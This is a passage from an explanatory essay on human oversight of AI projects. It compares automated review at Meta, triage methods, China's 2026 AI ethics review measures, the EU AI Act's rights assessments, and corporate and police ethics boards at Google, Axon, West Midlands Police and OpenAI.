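No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on whether these automated reviews satisfy the FTC's order. Bloomberg Government reports little precedent for how regulators view automated tools at a company under such an order. In a U.S. Senate (2025) letter mainly about fraudulent advertising, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised Meta for cutting staff who worked on the required reviews. Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that the court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement and the FTC has none, according to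 Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

These product reviews are separate from content review, in which Meta checks what users post. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already did half of that work by June 2026. A mistake in content review may leave one harmful post online, but one in a product review can change what billions of people see.

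### An online tool for exempting research

American officials considered a similar shortcut for research on human subjects a decade ago. Federal rules exempt some low-risk studies, such as many surveys and studies of ordinary teaching methods, from full review by an institutional review board (IRB). The rules did not specify who at a university should decide whether a study was exempt. The federal office in charge recommended that researchers not make this decision about their own work, because they have a conflict of interest.

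In 2015, federal agencies proposed an online tool to decide whether studies were exempt. Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) explains how it would have worked. A researcher would answer questions about a study, and the tool would make the decision. If the answers were accurate, the university could rely on the result as a "safe harbor", meaning that regulators would accept it. Universities that chose not to use the tool would need a knowledgeable person to decide.

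Roughly half of the about 280 comments were in favour. Supporters expected faster decisions, and some complained of long waits for an IRB to confirm that a study needed no review. Opponents worried that researchers would slant their answers to get an exemption, or would misunderstand categories that even experienced IRB staff found difficult. One research organisation feared losing the conversations in which IRB staff explain the rules to researchers. Other commenters pointed out that researchers can already mislead an IRB, and that a good tool could check some answers against each other.

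Most commenters said they could not respond properly without seeing the tool, which did not yet exist. Many wanted universities to test and validate it before anyone relied on it. The agencies left it out of the 2017 rule "at this time", but said they still believed a well-designed and validated tool could work. They promised to seek comments on any future version.

Regulators postponed the tool for deciding which studies are exempt because they lacked evidence for it, not because they rejected automation in principle. They did let more studies avoid full review by creating new categories of exempt research, some of which require a limited IRB review of privacy safeguards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) offers a short online questionnaire about exemption, but Advarra's *NIH Decision Tool Updated to Incorporate Revised Common Rule* reports that NIH warns researchers not to use it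 as the sole basis for a decision.

To run the kind of test those commenters wanted, a company could take 50 past projects and have two people fill in the triage questionnaire for each, one from the team that built the product and one from outside. If the outsiders' answers sent many more projects to the ethics board, the problem might be the builders' answers rather than the program's rules. In that case, adding more rules would not help much, and the company would need somebody else to answer the questions, or at least to check the answers against the product.

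### Choosing what people see

Triage by questionnaire usually relies on risk categories, but there are other ways to decide which projects people should see:

| Method | When the hiring tool would reach the board | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | The company lists hiring as high-risk | Dangers in a category that looks safe |
| Model uncertainty | A model cannot predict the board's view of it | Dangers that a model confidently overlooks |
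| Random sample | Auditors happen to draw it | Most rare dangers |
| Appeal | Somebody complains about it | Harms that people do not notice or report |

Risk categories are easy to publish, so outsiders can dispute them. Canada's score-based levels are one example, and China's rules allow a simplified review for some lower-risk projects. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes risk categories for individual AI systems. In the most sensitive cases, people keep ultimate authority, for example by approving or rejecting a program's safety predictions in a clinical trial. In medium- and high-risk cases, people take an active part in decisions, such as whether a patient is eligible for a trial. In low-risk cases, the program works alone while people monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.

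Their low-risk example is a program that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes a report to a person if there is doubt about how serious the side effect is. That exception is essential because a report is low-risk only if a person or the program has correctly judged the side effect to be minor. Products also have to be judged correctly. A vendor might describe the hiring tool as a scheduling aid that happens to list applicants in order, and a company that sorted products by their descriptions could clear it.

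Uncertainty offers a more flexible approach. Earlier research on "learning to defer" trained programs to hand whole cases to people. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study which parts of a case to hand over. An AI system first assesses every aspect of the case, and a person then judges only a few. In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking a person about one aspect is:

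value = relevance² × unexplained variation

The relevance of an aspect of a system is how strongly people's judgements of it affect the overall verdict, and its unexplained variation is how much those judgements vary in ways the AI cannot predict. Suppose a hiring tool's fairness has a relevance of 0.8 and an unexplained variation of 1, while the clarity of its documents has a relevance of 0.2 and an unexplained variation of 4. The value of asking a person is the relevance squared times the unexplained variation, which is 0.64 for fairness and 0.16 for clarity. Asking about fairness is therefore more useful, even though the AI is much worse at predicting what people will think of the documents.

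Tan and colleagues tested their method on peer review rather than ethics review. They used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021, and divided the reviewers' opinions into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. Three inexpensive language models assessed the same aspects. The researchers aimed to predict the average score that the human reviewers gave each paper.

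The models judged papers poorly on their own. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. But when Tan and colleagues combined its assessments with human judgements on three aspects, the predictions differed from the average score by 0.475 points, compared with 0.481 for human judgements on all ten. With the other two models, the error was within 0.013 points of the error from human judgements alone on all ten aspects.

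The method picked the same three aspects, evidence, originality and significance, for every paper. A fixed list of those three did equally well, so the sophisticated method was useful here mainly for discovering a simple rule. Choosing aspects at random worked considerably worse, as did choosing those on which the AI was likely to disagree most with people.

The method never chose ethics because only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, so human judgements of ethics hardly varied from paper to paper. Under the formula, if people raise a particular danger in only 2% of an ethics board's cases, the variation is at most about 0.02, and even with a relevance of 1 the value of asking about it is tiny compared with the 0.64 for fairness. A method that selects the most informative questions will therefore tend to skip rare dangers, however severe they are.

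Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess aspects like ethics, safety, privacy and legal compliance, whatever the formula's result. In their data, adding ethics required one extra human judgement and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. They also want the final decision to stay with a qualified person who can see which aspects nobody has checked and can order a full review.

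The results come from old reviews, and a language model extracted the human judgements from the reviewers' text. Nobody yet knows, therefore, whether the method would improve real decisions or save reviewers time. An ethics board would also have trouble adopting it directly, because it is designed to reproduce past verdicts, including their blind spots.

Random samples avoid that problem because they don't depend on anybody's idea of what is dangerous. Tan and colleagues recommend full human reviews of a random share of cases for this reason. A company can also make a small sample more useful by drawing most of it from projects where mistakes would do the most damage. Suppose 150 of the 900 cleared projects affect children or people's jobs, and these include three of the four harmful ones. If auditors draw 35 projects from that group and 10 from the other 750, their chance of including at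 least one harmful project rises from 19% to about 56%. The 10 projects from the larger group still give them some chance of finding harm where nobody expects it.

Appeals take little work until somebody complains, but they mostly reveal mistaken refusals. Complaints from the public also help only if somebody acts on them. Blumenthal and Hawley cite a Reuters report that Meta, by its own estimate, ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' reports of fraud. Those reports were about scams rather than Meta's product reviews, but an applicant's complaint about a hiring tool could be ignored or wrongly rejected too. A company that relies on appeals to catch what its triage misses should also send the ethics board a sample of the rejected complaints.

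## Who can overrule or ignore an ethics board?

A project can go ahead even after an ethics board has clearly rejected it. The company may be free to ignore the decision, a higher body may reverse it, or the company may close the board down. How much a refusal of the hiring tool would matter depends on who appoints the board, what it has the power to stop, and who can reverse its decisions.

China now has national rules on these questions. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments adopted trial measures for the ethics review of AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes a full English translation, gives 3 April as the date of issue. The measures build on general rules for science and technology from 2023, which still govern anything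 the new measures leave out. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English version of the 2023 rules.

### China's ethics committees

The 2026 measures refer back to a 2023 rule, which requires an organisation working on AI to have an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the rules do not define. Geopolitechs' commentary describes the duty somewhat more broadly, as applying to every university, research institute and company that develops AI. An organisation with no committee, or an inadequate one, must take its project to an outside review and service centre.

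A project needs review if it may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. A Chinese vendor developing the hiring tool would probably have to apply, since biased rankings could violate people's dignity. Whether a company buying the finished tool would have to apply is less clear, because the measures mainly address research and development. The applicant describes the algorithms, data, tests and intended users, and supplies its own risk assessment. Like an EPS board, the committee therefore begins with evidence from people who want the project to go ahead.

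Each committee has at least seven members, including experts in AI, ethics and law, people of different genders, and some people from outside the organisation. Members serve for up to five years and may serve again. The organisation must provide staff, an office and money, and let the committee work independently. But the organisation sets up the committee, so a member who hopes for another term has some reason to avoid displeasing management.

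At least five members must attend a meeting, and at least two-thirds of those present must support a decision. The committee can approve a project, send it back for changes and a second review, or refuse it. Geopolitechs translates the second outcome as "approval after modification", but the ministry's official explanation of the measures, 工业和信息化部's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), uses a phrase meaning "review again after modification". A vendor therefore cannot start work just by promising to make the changes.

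The two-thirds rule makes a committee much more cautious than a simple majority would. If five members attend, four must agree. If each member independently has a 70% chance of being right, the committee would approve a harmful tool about 3% of the time, compared with about 16% under a simple majority. But it would also approve a sound tool only 53% of the time on a first vote, instead of 84%. A three-to-two split produces no decision, and the vendor has to wait because it may not begin without approval.

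The committee normally has 30 days to decide, though it can extend the deadline for complex cases. A vendor that objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are good enough, the committee decides again within seven working days. The rules give management no power to approve what the committee has refused, so on paper the committee has a veto much like an American IRB's. The authorities can punish an organisation that starts without approval or interferes with a review.

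The committee must normally review an approved project again within 12 months, and it can suspend or end the project if the risks have changed. It can use a simplified procedure for projects no riskier than everyday life, for small changes to an approved plan, and for follow-up reviews of projects that have not changed much. The chair assigns at least two members to these cases. If any of them has doubts, reaches a negative view or disagrees with the others, the case goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should finish its review within 72 hours.

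### Experts who check the committee

Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The hiring tool does not clearly belong to any of these, although it could keep people out of work. The list reflects the government's priorities, much as the EPS questionnaires reflect what Brazilian law already covered.

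The experts review only projects that have passed the committee's first review, so they can catch mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals. Appeals mostly reveal mistaken refusals, so the second review is more useful to the people a system might harm.

A local authority or government ministry organises the panel, which has at least five experts, none of whom may have sat on the committee that made the first decision. They check whether that decision followed the law and assessed the risks reasonably, and at least two-thirds of the whole panel must support the verdict. They should report within 30 days, so a project on the list may spend two months in review even if nobody asks for an extension. In an emergency, the committee should finish its part within 36 hours.

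The committee still formally makes the final decision, "based on" the experts' advice. But the 2023 rules also let the authorities punish an organisation that carries out a listed project without passing the expert review. A committee could hardly approve a project that the expert panel had rejected, so in practice the panel has a veto.

The second review also has a large exception. An organisation may skip the expert review if another government procedure already makes ethics a condition of registering or approving the system. The ministry says this reduces the burden on companies and can apply to recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Many systems that influence public opinion belong to those areas, so the exception could exempt much of the second category. Whether people lose protection depends on how seriously officials examine ethics in the other procedure.

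### The 2026 pilots

The government is still working out how to put these rules into practice. In May 2026 the ministry announced a pilot programme in the provinces that host national AI development zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The pilots are meant to help organisations set up committees, explore how to build service centres, carry out reviews and turn the experience into technical standards. On 26 August the ministry said that several cities were now taking part, according to 姜's Beijing News report *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026), but it gave no figures on how many projects the committees had reviewed, refused or changed.

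The service centres are also at an early stage. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that a research institute under the ministry is preparing one that would both review AI systems and advise companies, with work due to speed up in the second half of 2026. The measures forbid a centre from doing both the first and second reviews of the same project, but not from advising a company on its application and then reviewing that application, which seems a more likely conflict of interest.

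Some Chinese specialists doubt that committees have the necessary skills. *AI与伦理* (张, 2026), a China Science Daily report from a medical ethics conference, quotes Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University as saying that committees vary widely in ability and that few members can be familiar with every new technology. Liu was talking about medical committees, which have had longer to learn the job than the new AI committees. Liu suggests that a committee without a relevant expert should at least hire an independent adviser. The AI measures allow this, but the adviser cannot vote.

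Liu also warns against relying too much on another institution's approval. A leading hospital may be able to control risks that a weaker hospital running the same study could not. The same problem could arise under the AI measures, which let organisations running a joint project recognise one another's reviews. If one company's committee approved the hiring tool assuming that trained recruiters would check its rankings, that approval would mean little at a partner company with no recruiters available to do so.

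Better-trained members would still have to decide what counts as passing. The measures tell committees to consider whether a project promotes human well-being, prevents discrimination, remains under control, is adequately explained, keeps records and protects privacy. They do not specify how large a gap between men and women would count as discrimination, so two committees could follow the procedure perfectly and reach opposite verdicts on the eight-point gap. *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (刘, 2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan raised this complaint at the launch of a national society for science and technology ethics in November 2026, saying that ethical proposals are hard to apply because they have principles but no concrete standards of measurement.

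### The European Union leaves it to the user

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to assess how certain high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them, but it doesn't require an ethics board. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, whom it may affect, and how it could harm them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how somebody can complain. It then sends the results to a national regulator.

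The organisation does not need the regulator's permission to proceed, and the Act does not require a vote, an independent reviewer or a particular level of safety for this assessment. If a public hospital found that the hiring tool treated parents badly and decided that this was acceptable, the assessment itself would not stop the hospital from using the tool. Laws against discrimination might, and the regulator could at least use the assessment as a starting point.

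The duty to do the assessment covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that score people for credit or for life and health insurance. The Act classes hiring software as high-risk, but only the public hospital would have to do the assessment if it and an ordinary private company bought the same hiring tool, even if the company received far more applications.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of the duty, but that date may no longer apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, with 2 December 2027 as the latest start date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Under the Act's original terms, most systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design.

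EU-funded research projects also undergo an outside check. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) proposes a method for projects funded through Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Researchers use one questionnaire to assess their own project, and the ethics reviewers who examine it use another. Mantelero wrote the note for the European Commission, but it is not official Commission guidance and creates no new obligations. Mantelero also warns that reviewers may assess very similar projects differently.

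Reviewers can influence researchers when they control funding, as in the Stanford review. A bank that assesses its own credit-scoring program has no comparable reason to satisfy another reviewer. It could voluntarily appoint an ethics board, but the bank would decide what the board could do.

### Boards that companies and police forces chose to have

In March 2019 Google announced an ethics council of eight outsiders, who would meet four times that year to advise on questions such as face recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

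The employees objected to the council's membership, but its powers would have been weak with any members. Google had chosen all of them, and the council could not stop any project. Google could also close the council without anyone's consent, so the council would have had to be careful about giving unwelcome advice.

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do it. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools. The board had not reviewed that plan. Nine of its 12 members resigned, and Axon's chief executive, Rick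 Smith, paused the project.

The members got much of what they wanted, but only by resigning, and resignation is a threat that works best once. It also isn't clear how much credit they deserve, because strong public criticism of the announcement might have been enough to stop the project.

Axon's earlier concession didn't last either. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. The technology had improved since 2019, so a new board might have reached a different view. But the original arrangement didn't require Axon to persuade anyone before it changed course.

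West Midlands Police, in England, has had a data ethics committee since 2019. The force set it up with the local police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, to advise them both on projects such as programs that predict crime. The committee's members come from outside the force, and it publishes papers and minutes. The chief constable makes the operational decisions and may reject the committee's advice.

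One of the committee's best-known cases was a program to predict which people would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife. The developers discovered a coding error that had made the predictions look much more accurate than they were. *Wired* reported in August 2020 that the committee had unanimously declined to support further work on the program in that form, and that the police had stopped developing it. The coding error might have ended the project anyway, but the committee made it harder to continue the project quietly, and its published papers let outsiders learn that the program had failed.

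OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal powers of these bodies. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI recorded the committee's powers in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured its business in October 2025. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even if the company's own rules would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

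A few days after the agreements, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to say, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore know much more about the committee's powers than about how it has used them. If it had never used them, that could mean every release was safe enough, staff fixed problems because they expected it to object, or it was reluctant to object. The committee deals only with safety and security, so it could presumably stop a model that helped people make weapons, but it might have no authority over one that put thousands of recruiters out of work.

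| Body | Who appoints its members | What it can stop | Who can ignore or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ethics committee | The organisation it reviews | Projects that need review | An expert panel, if the committee approves a listed project |
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | Nothing | Google |
| Axon's board, until 2022 | Axon | Nothing | Axon's management |
| West Midlands Police committee | The force and the commissioner | Nothing | The chief constable |
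| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The release of a model | The foundation's board, by changing the committee |

### Five design choices

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier advise companies on five choices in designing an AI ethics board: its responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision-making process and resources. They set out options rather than recommend a single design. The cases above suggest that a mistake in one choice can undo good work on the others.

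Axon's board had capable members and a record of influence. Its weakness was that the company could announce a product the board had not reviewed. A better description of the board's responsibilities would have listed the events that required a review, such as a new weapon or a new group of people on whom police might use an old one. The Chinese measures come closer to this because they require review before work starts. For the hiring tool, the company could forbid anyone to sign a contract for software that ranks people until the board has ruled on it, and have its finance department refuse payment without that ruling.

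A board's legal form determines how hard it is to abolish. Google's council could last only as long as Google wanted it. OpenAI's committee is part of the foundation that controls the company, and two attorneys general have its powers in writing, so abolishing it would be much more public. Schuett and colleagues also consider boards outside the company, which could have a contract with it or be a separate legal entity. A contract helps only if the board can enforce it. If the company used the hiring tool after the board had refused it, somebody would need both the legal right and the money to sue.

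Google's immediate crisis was about who sat on its board, but removing one member would still have left Google choosing the rest. A company could let outside groups nominate some members, or appoint people for a single long term so that they don't have to please anyone to keep their seats. But a disability charity might nominate somebody who knows little about software, and a long term could leave the company stuck for years with a member who doesn't read the board's papers. As a compromise, the Chinese rules require some outsiders on each committee but allow reappointment.

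The Axon board's vote was only advice, but it would have had more force under other decision rules. Eight votes out of 12 is exactly two-thirds, which would have been enough for a refusal under the Chinese rule. Under the contract that Schuett and colleagues imagine, Axon's directors could have overridden the board only by voting at least two to one in favour of the trial. Even a binding vote against the police trial would not have covered drones in schools unless the board's responsibilities had included them, because a board can only block projects that come before it.

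A board's resources are easy to neglect because people rarely resign over a lack of them. A board needs time, staff, access to test results and perhaps its own lawyer. Kolter's right to attend company board meetings is one such resource, because a committee that first hears about a release just before launch can do little except delay it. The board reviewing the hiring tool might have an absolute veto but receive only the vendor's brochure. It would then have to either refuse a tool it knew little about or approve it on trust.

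### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of these bodies often accuse their creators of ethics washing, or setting up reviews just for show. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in 2019, and had helped draft a list of uses that Europe should never allow. By his account, the group removed the phrase "red lines" and softened the list under pressure from members who wanted a more positive document. He called the process ethics washing, though he also thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

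Corrêa and colleagues fear the same from a bad EPS board, but even a good board would not remove the danger, because the developer can ignore its recommendations. A vendor could submit the hiring tool, receive a high impact rating for fairness, change nothing, and truthfully tell customers that it had completed an independent ethics assessment. The designers of such a service could prevent this by letting a vendor advertise the assessment only if it also published the ratings and its response to each recommendation.

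Ethics washing is hard to prove from the outside because the charge is partly about motives. A company's record is easier to examine. Suppose an ethics board reviews 60 projects in a year and advises against 12. If the company drops three of them, redesigns six and goes ahead with three unchanged, the board has clearly had some effect, and critics can concentrate on the last three. If all 12 went ahead unchanged, the company would need to justify overruling the board every time.

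A board may never object because the projects are good, because its members are timid, or because the company keeps its worst projects away from them. An outsider could tell these explanations apart only with a list of the projects the board did not see. This problem also affects large review systems inside companies, such as Meta's product reviews, where most outsiders see neither the projects nor the decisions.

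Binding power does not rule out ethics washing either. A company could give its board an absolute veto over a few harmless products and advertise the veto. It could also appoint members who would never use a veto.

### Why a company might follow advice

The argument for advisory boards is that people often take advice. Most of the researchers who answered Stanford's survey believed the review had influenced their design, and Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for years on its board's advice. A board that can only advise may also hear about more concerns, because engineers might discuss a half-formed worry with an adviser but hide it from someone who could cancel their project.

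Some managers will follow good advice because it persuades them. Others will follow it only if ignoring it costs too much. For the second kind, advice changes the decision when:

*p* × *R* > *V*

Here *p* is the chance that the public learns the company ignored its board, *R* is the cost of the resulting damage, and *V* is what the company gains by going ahead. Suppose the hiring tool would save the company £200,000, and a scandal would cost it £1 million. If the board's advice is confidential and has a 5% chance of leaking, the expected cost of ignoring it is £50,000, and a manager who cares only about money will buy the tool. If the board publishes its advice and the chance rises to 60%, the expected cost is £600,000, which is more than the tool would save, so the manager has a good reason to listen even though the board has no more formal power than before.

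An ethics board's advice is likely to fail when a company has more to gain from ignoring it than it would lose through damage to its reputation. A little-known firm may have hardly any reputation to lose, and a product worth billions may outweigh any plausible scandal. Advice therefore has the least influence on the companies with the most to gain, where a binding veto would be most valuable but also most expensive for the company to grant.

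If an ethics board publishes its opinions, vendors may refuse to share test results that could appear in them, and members may write more cautiously if they expect journalists to read their reasons. A company could agree in advance that the board will keep trade secrets out of its opinions but may publish its verdict and main reasons without asking permission. Axon's board did something similar in June 2022, when it publicly criticised Axon's plan for drones in schools on the day the company announced it.
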